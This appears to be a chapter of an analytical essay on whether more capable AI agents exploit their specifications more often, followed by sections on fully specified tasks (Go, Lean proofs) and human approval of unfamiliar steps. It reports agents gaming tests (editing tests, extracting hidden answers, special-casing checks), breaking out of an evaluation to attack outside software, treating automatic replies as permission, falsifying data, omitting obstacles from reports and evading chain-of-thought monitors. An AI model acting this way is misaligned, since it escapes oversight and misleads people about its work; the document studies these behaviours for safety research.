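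## Whether more capable agents exploit their instructions more often

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It tested the model as an *agent*, which worked through each task by itself, writing and running code. The estimate, published in June 2026, was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

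If the proportionality claim is right, exploits should become more common as agents become more capable, unless developers also improve their specifications. Developers and outside testers have published enough figures on successive models to check this, although METR's result shows one reason the check is difficult.

### How cheating distorts a measure of ability

METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts a run as cheating if the model does better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

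| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drops them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts a day-long task ten times, solves it honestly four times, fails twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the cheating runs are excluded, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so the first rule puts it below a day and the other two put it above a day.

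No rule for counting the existing runs can establish how often the model would have solved these tasks if it couldn't cheat, because a model that took a shortcut might or might not have been able to solve the task honestly. Dropping the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It believes that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models, but it bases this on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

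The proportionality claim is hard to test because an agent's usefulness is usually measured by its score, and undetected exploits raise that score. An agent that cheated more would look more capable, so exploits and capability could appear to rise together even if there were no real connection between them.

METR's own tests provide some evidence of a rise. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item by Smith, gives the earlier GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count as successes. Counting exploits therefore multiplies its horizon by 2.3, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is weak evidence because of the source of the GPT-5.4 figures and because METR's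 tasks can't reliably measure horizons anywhere near 270 hours. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### Tasks that only an exploit can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids having to separate honest successes from exploits by making honest success impossible. It uses programming tasks from two existing benchmarks, with the software tests altered to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the agent has to write a function that counts certain whole numbers, and the altered test requires 3 for an input whose correct answer is 2. The researchers told the agents to follow the written instructions and not to modify the tests, so an agent can pass only by violating its instructions, and the pass rate equals the exploit rate.

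They used a language model to alter each task in two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, while the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it. Some tasks came from SWE-bench, which involves fixing real software with many files. The team removed any altered SWE-bench task that the known correct solution could still pass, or that an agent could pass by doing nothing, which left 349 tasks in each version. Another 103 came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short, self-contained problems.

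GPT-5, the highest-performing model in the study, used an exploit in 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, the rate was 49 percent for OpenAI's older model o3 and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 used exploits so rarely that the team had only 13 cases to classify from two set-ups of 349 tasks each. Zhong and colleagues conclude that more capable models generally had higher rates, as one would expect from the proportionality claim. Among the Claude models, however, the newer and more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 used exploits less often than the older Sonnet 3.7.

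The short problems produced far fewer exploits, and GPT-5's rate on the one-off version was only 2.9 percent. One model's rate can therefore vary more between two sets of tasks than rates vary between models on the same set.

The ban on modifying the tests worked like other blacklists. Some agents edited the tests anyway, which accounted for more than 79 percent of the exploits by Claude models on the conflicting tasks. Others found similar exploits that left the tests unchanged. One agent wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the result that test required. GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any text, so a test requiring it to equal two different words passed.

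These rates don't measure how often agents use exploits in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. The situation is still partly realistic, because real software tests also contain mistakes.

### What changes the rate within one model

Comparing two models can't isolate the effect of capability, since they differ in many other ways. Zhong and colleagues also kept the model fixed and changed its instructions or working conditions, which tests more directly whether usefulness and exploits rise together.

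| Change | Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Exploits on conflicting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter wording (short problems) | GPT-5 | no significant difference | from 92% to 1% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5 | relatively small loss | from 54% to 9% |
| Several submissions instead of one | average of all models | from 80% to 83% | from 33% to 38% |
| Hiding the tests | several | lower | to near zero |

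Allowing several submissions fits the proportionality claim well. An agent that learns which tests it failed can correct real mistakes, but it can also aim an exploit at those tests. On average, allowing several submissions raised the agents' performance on ordinary tasks by three percentage points and their exploit rate by five. Hiding the tests also fits the claim, because the agents lose information that helps them do honest work. But when the agents could read the tests and not change them, performance on ordinary tasks recovered and one class of exploits stopped working.

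The effect of prompt wording doesn't fit this explanation at all. The loosest prompt asked for a function that followed the instructions and passed all the tests. The strictest told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not adapt the code to pass. The strictest prompt removed nearly all of GPT-5's exploits on the short problems, with no measurable downside. The effect was smaller elsewhere. The exploit rate for o3 fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent, and on the SWE-bench tasks GPT-5's rate was 66 percent with a looser prompt and 54 percent with a strict one.

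A defender of proportionality could reply that a stricter prompt is a better specification, and that the claim only covers specifications of a given quality. That is a fair reading, but it makes the claim much less worrying, since a few sentences were enough to change the ratio. A more serious limitation is that the strict prompt described the exact conflict the researchers had planted, and designers can't warn an agent about an exploit they don't foresee.

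### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is clearly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished.

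In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents broke out of one of the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The incident centered on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model.

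After the incident, OpenAI built a test that gives an agent one of the hardest problems from this benchmark. The test also places a second copy of the kind of answer the agent is looking for in a part of the environment that is outside its assignment, where the copy is easier to reach. The system card also includes results from AISI and from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo's main test was a simulated research task in which an agent could falsify data labels. The table combines these results with the comparison AISI published later in September.

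| What the agent did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went after the planted answer outside its assignment | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past an automatic reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user first | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
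| Falsified data labels | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed a simulated attack outside its assignment | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The more capable model did better on six of the seven measures. On the planted answers, it also solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3 percent of runs, so it was more useful than the fall in exploits alone would suggest. These results contradict the idea that a more capable agent must exploit its instructions more often. It might still do so if nothing else changed, but the results don't test this because OpenAI had also changed the training data and the way it graded the model during reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it didn't train the model on planted answers like those in its test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

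AISI's result shows the clearest rise with capability. Over three successive models, the attack rate went from 0 to 6.3 to 29.2 percent. The test, run entirely in simulation, gives the agent a difficult security challenge in which earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. It records whether the agent attacks software outside the challenge that other people depend on (a supply-chain attack). GPT-5.5, the earliest of the three models, never completed an attack, although Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* notes that AISI ran fewer tests on it. AISI tested Astra without the classifiers that normally block such behaviour.

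Part of that increase may come from skill, since a model that was equally willing but worse at hacking would have completed fewer attacks. Skill may not explain all of it, because AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate than the two older models. Yet Astra was the only one of the three that asked for permission first. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

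The wording of the assignment again made a large difference. In AISI results that OpenAI included in its system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. AISI later tried a whitelist, telling the agent that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Complete attacks still occurred occasionally, because a written whitelist restricts an agent only if the agent follows it.

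### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (Digital Trends) reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set. It was less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it carried on without asking for permission, sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe, and was less reliable in explaining what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

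This is probably the best example for defenders of the proportionality claim, and it suggests how the two effects could be connected. An agent that gives up less easily keeps looking for a way past obstacles. This persistence is useful when the obstacle is a bug, but it produces a violation when the obstacle is a limit on what the agent may do. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra similarly attributes misbehaviour in programming tasks to over-eagerness to finish and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Training that rewards finishing the task without also teaching the agent to tell bugs from limits would probably increase both useful persistence and violations. However, the press reports give no rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so they don't show whether the violations grew in proportion to the benefit.

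The next model was more capable but didn't continue the pattern. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a November 2026 review of OpenAI's system card by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. It was more likely, however, to leave known obstacles out of its reports. On AISI's simulated company network, it succeeded in all 12 attempts, faster and more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra.

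The review interprets the similar scores more pessimistically. It argues that as models improve, evaluations become more misleading and the models become harder to control, so keeping the same score means falling behind. This may be right, but it concerns how far to trust the measurements, which show more capable models misbehaving at roughly the same rate as less capable ones.

### Comparisons across developers and model sizes

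AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined whether cheating varied with capability among several developers' models in its cybersecurity tests. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI infers that training details, including training meant to make models behave well, matter a great deal alongside raw ability. That is a plausible explanation for the lack of a clear trend, but the comparison doesn't test it separately.

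The ranking of models can depend strongly on the setting. In later routine security tests, AISI found 19 cases in which agents had acted outside their permitted scope, across 10 of 122 runs. Two of the cases came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which implies that about nine of its 43 runs were affected. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore went out of scope less often than Mythos 5, although it had the highest cheating rate in METR's tests. AISI followed up in October by examining why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

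The ideal comparison would use models of different sizes, trained in the same way and tested on the same tasks. In OpenAI's figures, the GPT-5.6 family comes closest. Its members, Luna, Terra and Sol, came out as one generation, although their training may have differed. They scored 55.7, 57.7 and 60.5 on a benchmark of medical questions for clinicians. In office work without rules on when to ask the user, their rates of unintended outcomes were 19.7, 13.5 and 18.8 percent. Terra, the middle model, had the lowest rate, and Sol, the most capable, had a slightly lower rate than Luna, the least capable. Three models are too few to rule out a trend, and a medical benchmark is only a rough guide to ability as an agent.

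### Other reasons the rates are hard to compare

Task difficulty could affect the comparison in either direction. If testers keep the tasks the same, a more capable agent can solve more of them honestly and has less reason to cheat. If they choose harder tasks for each new generation, every model keeps failing, and models tend to cheat more after they fail. But Zhong and colleagues found that agents exploited impossible tasks more often when the original version was easy. They suggest that even a cheating agent needs more time to navigate a complicated program.

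The testers also count different things. AISI's July study counts attempts, successful or not, while *ImpossibleBench* counts only exploits that pass. OpenAI's office tests count outcomes such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data, which an agent could cause through carelessness without exploiting any score. One of these rates can rise while another falls, so it would be a mistake to join figures from different testers into a single curve.

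Many of the rates also depend on another language model to spot the misbehaviour. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models as monitors, the monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the exploits on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. They missed one exploit because the agent had described it as a way of keeping the program compatible with older versions. If more capable agents produce more convincing explanations of this kind, their measured rates could fall even if they exploit their instructions just as often.

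OpenAI's largest comparison is open to this doubt. The company took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its programming tool, and had each model produce a new final turn. A monitor flagged 73 serious cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and the same system card reports that Astra's is less likely to contain incriminating information. In a separate test of whether models could alter their written reasoning on request, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time on chains of medium length and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent. The results for the planted answers don't have this weakness, because OpenAI counted attacks in that test.

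Models may also behave better or worse because they suspect they are being tested. In the Codex comparison, Astra mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in 9.6 percent of cases, and Sol did in 2.8 percent. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had mentioned it, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags, which is reassuring but only accounts for suspicions that the models wrote down. Apollo found such remarks in about half of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rates in its own tests are not substantial evidence either way. The same uncertainty weakens the evidence against Astra from AISI's simulated attacks, since Astra might attack only when it believes that the targets aren't real.

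All these figures measure how often agents misbehave, not how much harm they do. AISI warns that the consequences could grow with capability even if the rate of cheating didn't, because a more capable agent may find more damaging methods that are harder to detect. OpenAI's test of warnings and access barriers, where the rate fell from 64 to 19 percent, mostly involves low-stakes situations. A successful attack on software that many people depend on could do far more damage than many of those violations.

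## Tasks whose specification is complete

The rules of a board game are unambiguous, unlike the instructions given to the agents in those tests, which left open questions such as whether an automatic reply counted as permission. If a specification captures everything people want from a solution, specification error is zero for every solution, however unfamiliar, and designers can widen the search without adding specification error. Board games and formal proofs come closest to having such a specification.

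### Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. The rules settle which moves are legal, when the game ends and how to count the score. Winning by those rules is all anyone wants from a Go program, so, as in chess, any win it finds is a real one.

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. In the second game, which it won, AlphaGo played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play in that kind of position. Commentators at first suspected a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had estimated that a human would choose the move about one time in 10,000.

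Keeping AlphaGo close to human play would almost always have blocked this move. Given that estimate, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ and human play as its base distribution would have chosen it at most one time in 1,000. Nobody had to understand the move to know that a win with it would count.

An optimizer can still make mistakes when its task is completely specified. AlphaGo couldn't follow every line of play to the end, so it relied partly on a learned estimate of who was ahead. In the fourth game, it misjudged its position after an unexpected move by Lee, and lost. Learned estimates have errors, but the final count in Go is exact, so AlphaGo's mistake couldn't be scored as a win. With a faulty score, it might have been.

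Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked beyond Move 37 to find out how much human players had been missing. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, they analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. A smaller gap meant a better move. To measure novelty, they looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the data had played before.

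The quality of play among human Go players was almost flat for 66 years. It rose markedly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, and afterwards the gap narrowed to 0.09.

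Shin and colleagues found the same improvement among the roughly 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also appeared between moves 21 and 50, by which point nearly every game has moved beyond known positions. This suggests that memorising the programs' moves does not fully explain the improvement. However, the study compares two periods rather than players with and without access to the programs, so other changes around 2016 may have contributed. It also relies on KataGo's estimates to measure quality.

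Even so, professionals seem to have limited themselves for decades to moves they agreed were reasonable, excluding better ones. They played better once they loosened that limit, although what counted as winning had not changed.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians want to know whether a theorem is true, but a convincing proof can contain a mistake that readers miss. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, this is the first of five risks listed in the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that an international group of mathematicians published in June 2026.

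Checking by hand also limits how widely anyone can search. Quanta Magazine describes how Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT on a problem in optimization theory that had been open for 42 years. The model repeatedly gave him incorrect proofs that contained useful steps. He checked each one and fed the correct parts back, so the search could go no faster than he could find the mistakes. He proved a simplified version in about 12 hours over three days, and the full result a few days later.

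A *proof assistant* takes over this checking. In Lean, the one that most AI developers use, the user first writes the theorem in a formal language. The proof is then a piece of code that derives the theorem from axioms and earlier theorems by fixed logical rules, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step. Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. A proof can write the two numbers as $a+a$ and $b+b$ and offer $a+b$ as half of the total. The kernel then confirms that

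$$(a+a)+(b+b) = (a+b)+(a+b)$$

follows from the rules of addition. If the proof offered $a+2b$ instead, the kernel would reject it, however persuasive the explanation that came with it.

Lean also lets users mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and fill it in later. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have written in Lean. Because of such gaps, the paper requires both that the kernel accept a proof and that the proof not rely on "sorry" or any other forbidden axiom.

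Lean's kernel applies the same rules to a bizarre proof as to a textbook one, so someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can accept either equally safely. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems likewise accepts any solution that is correct and passes its tests, even if the code is unreadable. Strong selection is also harmless here, because a million attempts to prove a false statement will all fail unless the kernel has a bug or the axioms contradict each other. The earlier calculations assumed an exact verifier like this one, whereas AlphaEvolve's evaluators often checked only approximations.

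### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, some with Lean proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

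Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI also revised 14 more because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The kernel catches mistakes like a wrong sign in a formalized argument, but it can't detect a missing citation. Three withdrawals are a poor guide to the true error rate, because nobody could have reviewed hundreds of papers in a day.

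By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thought that some of the proofs that nobody had yet verified in Lean would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

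For those, mathematicians have to read the manuscripts, and the writing varies widely in quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of them, he would probably have deleted them. That is sensible for ordinary email, but here it would discard any correct results that were badly written. With a Lean proof, he could accept that a result was true before deciding whether to struggle through the text.

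However, a Lean proof shows only that a result is true. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had earlier presented results that each came with a Lean certificate. Experts who went through the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without citing it properly. Mathematicians also want a proof to be new and to credit the right people, but the specification that Lean checks doesn't include these requirements.

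### Misstated theorems

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement of the theorem, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses what people meant. Any specification error must therefore be in the statement.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Problem 124 asks when sums of powers of certain numbers can produce every sufficiently large whole number. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the version in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, and Lean confirmed the proof.

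In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on a forum for Lean users, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether Aristotle's solution was a big deal. Bloom replied that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors. Aristotle solved the easier one, which appeared in two fairly obscure collections of problems in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle solved the problem within hours.

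The Lean version at first had a second error, an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the result stood. According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof for problem 480 by exploiting a mistake in the formal statement. The proof was valid, but this was an exploit in the ordinary sense.

A larger study shows how common the problem can be. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and another part of the system filtered them. Mathematicians were then able to grade 200 of the remaining answers as right or wrong.

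| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not mean to ask | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers, but this would have raised the share of useful ones only from 6.5 to 21 percent. Most of the other answers that passed would have relied on the wrong meaning of a technical term, because Aletheia had not been given the website's conventions. In the rest, the problem itself was faulty. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, where Erdős had misstated it.

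These 50 answers cover only 7 percent of the 700 problems. They make up such a large share of the correct answers because a problem that a slip has made easy is far more likely to be solved than one as hard as Erdős intended. This is the optimizer's curse again, at a different stage. Searching harder for a proof of one fixed statement adds no error, but searching many statements for one that can be solved favours the misstated ones.

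*Formal Conjectures* uses this effect to find mistakes. It regularly runs AlphaProof and similar provers on the whole collection, and inspecting the results mostly reveals faulty statements. So far, 291 have been fixed. In at least 83 percent of these, the original problem was fine but had been translated into Lean incorrectly. Most of the remaining errors came from conventions that the original left unstated or from mistakes in the source.

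Formalizing Problem 978 improved its original statement. The problem asks whether a polynomial $f$ of degree $k$ takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the $(k-2)$th power of any prime. If one such power divides every value of $f$, the answer is trivially no. Erdős is unlikely to have meant to include that case, but a formal statement has to exclude it explicitly. After several attempts to write the problem in Lean, a condition excluding this case was added to the wording, along with two other conditions.

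The collection also contains 2,144 small test statements, which should be provable if the definitions are right. For example, if the definition of prime numbers included 1, the test statement that 1 is not prime could not be proved.

Misstatement is still usually easier to manage than a faulty reward. A theorem often takes a few lines to state, even if its proof takes a thousand pages, and people can check the statement before the search begins. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and published a Lean version. The Lean version proved a statement that, apart from technical changes, was already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, so OpenAI had not written its own specification.

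Readers can still be misled about what Lean has checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in OpenAI's accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof supports the theorem but not the argument that mathematicians have been trying to follow.

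### Software tests

Software tests check a program exactly on the cases they contain, but they usually cover only part of what people want. They can therefore be too lenient, as when GenProg got a sorting program to pass its tests by making it return an empty list. Tests can also be too strict.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers had widely used to compare models. At least 82 of the audited problems (59.4 percent) had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, but it is at least 16 percent.

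A test can reject good work. Suppose users report that a program crashes when it opens an empty file. The original programmer fixes this by adding a new function and writes a test that calls the function by name, although the report doesn't mention that function. Another programmer, or an AI agent, might stop the crash by changing a different part of the program and would fail the test, because the test in effect accepts only one known solution.

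The specification scores the new solution too low, which is the opposite of the error an exploit relies on. If the test checked only that the program opens an empty file without crashing, it would accept more good solutions and specify the task more accurately. The proportionality claim doesn't allow for cases like this, where loosening a restriction both adds usefulness and removes error. However, a test that checks too little would also pass a program that avoids the crash by refusing to open any file.

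### How much work has a complete specification

Even in mathematics, writing a complete specification can be laborious or not yet possible. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes formalizing a major result as "essentially an entirely separate project" on top of finding it. Some questions can't yet be stated in Lean. In the forum discussion of problem 124, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that Lean's main library lacked the definitions needed to state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

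A program can also check some answers exactly without a formal proof. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers are hard to find but easy for a program to test. Some ask for an object with certain properties, such as a network or an arrangement of points, and their specification is complete because the program can check every property.

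Others ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians have only approximated to many decimal places. The program accepts a formula if it matches up to 20 digits, which is strong evidence but not proof. A language model checks that the formula uses only permitted operations, so part of the specification is a learned judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol found six new results in this collection, although most leading models solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems.

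Outside mathematics and games, an exact check usually covers only part of a task. A hospital can use a program to confirm that a staff rota obeys every legal limit on working hours, but not that the nurses will find it fair. An optimizer restricted to rotas that pass this check can search freely without breaking the legal limits, but its score for fairness may still have all the faults of an ordinary specification.

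An optimizer may be able to act outside the game it is supposed to play. AlphaGo could only choose a point on the board, pass or resign, but an agent that played by running commands on the computer that kept the score could edit the record of the game. An agent working in Lean might weaken the theorem it was supposed to prove, add an axiom that makes the proof easier, or replace the checker with a program that approves everything.

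Designers can deal with much of this by taking only the finished proof from the agent and checking it on a separate machine against their own copy of the statement. The agent can then try any proof, as long as it can't access the machine that does the checking.

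## Approving unfamiliar solutions before they are used

Few tasks have a checker as reliable as a formal proof checker, but people can still review a solution before it is used. The optimizer could be allowed to propose anything, with a person required to approve whatever is unfamiliar. This is a middle course between a whitelist and free search. How much usefulness it preserves depends on how well people can judge solutions they could not have found themselves.

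### Flagging unfamiliar steps

Yudkowsky's version of this idea uses the burrito-making machine. The machine has seen burritos that people cooked from ordinary ingredients, so it plans to buy ingredients and cook them. It could also build a nanomachine that assembles a burrito molecule by molecule, but it ranks that plan lower because nobody makes burritos that way. If the nanomachine plan is much better in another respect, such as having milder side effects than every other plan, the machine flags the nanomachine step as unfamiliar and asks the user about it.

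Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* applies the idea to a machine that has to paint every car on Earth pink. The machine should ask before it develops new technology or takes control of new resources, and when its examples fit more than one goal. Suppose the training photos show camouflaged tanks only on sunny days and empty forests only on cloudy days. A machine that adopts the simplest rule will sort the photos by brightness. A machine that notices that several rules fit can ask about a tank on a cloudy day, and one answer will show whether the weather matters.

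A whitelist would exclude the nanomachine permanently, while flagging excludes it only until someone approves it. But the protection depends on the measure of familiarity, and Yudkowsky warns that a strong search may find loopholes in that measure too. For example, a plan could combine individually ordinary steps into something nobody has done before.

Measuring familiarity by appearance is especially risky, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a good one. A commenter on Arbital reports a real case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot, then trained it to produce that result. The robot put the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, although it was far from the slot. The commenter thinks the team fixed this by also giving the robot data on its joint positions.

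Reviewers' time is another limit. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps a day, one in 10,000 of them dangerous, and the designers can catch every dangerous step only by flagging 5 percent of all steps. The reviewer then gets 100 requests a day, which take nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each. Only one request in 500 is dangerous, so the reviewer may well start approving them without much thought. Flagging 1 percent would cut the work to a little over three hours, but some dangerous steps might get through. Mathematicians faced a similar problem with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

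### Christiano's objection to narrow concepts

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the discussion on Arbital that designers may not need to work on narrow concepts. If they can run a procedure that decides what counts as a burrito, they can reward the machine for burritos that pass. An ordinary learner should then pick up the concept "definitely a burrito" without special help, because making definite burritos reliably earns the reward. Without such a procedure, designers can only rely on the machine to extend the word to new cases as they would, which he considers hopeless.

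Christiano would have the AI treat an instruction such as "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve. Large side effects would be one reason to disapprove of a step, and the AI would learn to avoid them the same way it learned the rest of the task.

Yudkowsky doubted that a learner would choose ordinary burritos. If its positive examples are fresh and its negative examples are stale, the highest-scoring object might be far fresher than any real burrito. It might even be a strange object whose appearance makes people certain it is a burrito. He also worried that nobody could settle the disagreement in time, because a simple system might learn the concept well on problems like its training examples and fail only once it became powerful.

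Christiano thought the judge probably needs to be only modestly more capable than the machine it judges, which designers could achieve. If they evaluate only 1 percent of the burritos, the judge can use 50 times as much computing on each one as the machine used to make it, and total computing rises by only half. He also proposed having the judge evaluate steps before the machine takes them and examine the machine's internal computation. But the machine might still find a way to deceive the judge that the judge doesn't think of, and Christiano called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

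### Rewarding a forecast instead of an outcome

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned the approval of individual steps into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent multi-step exploits, such as disabling a sensor and later doing something the sensor would have detected.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers train an agent to choose the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximizes

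$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

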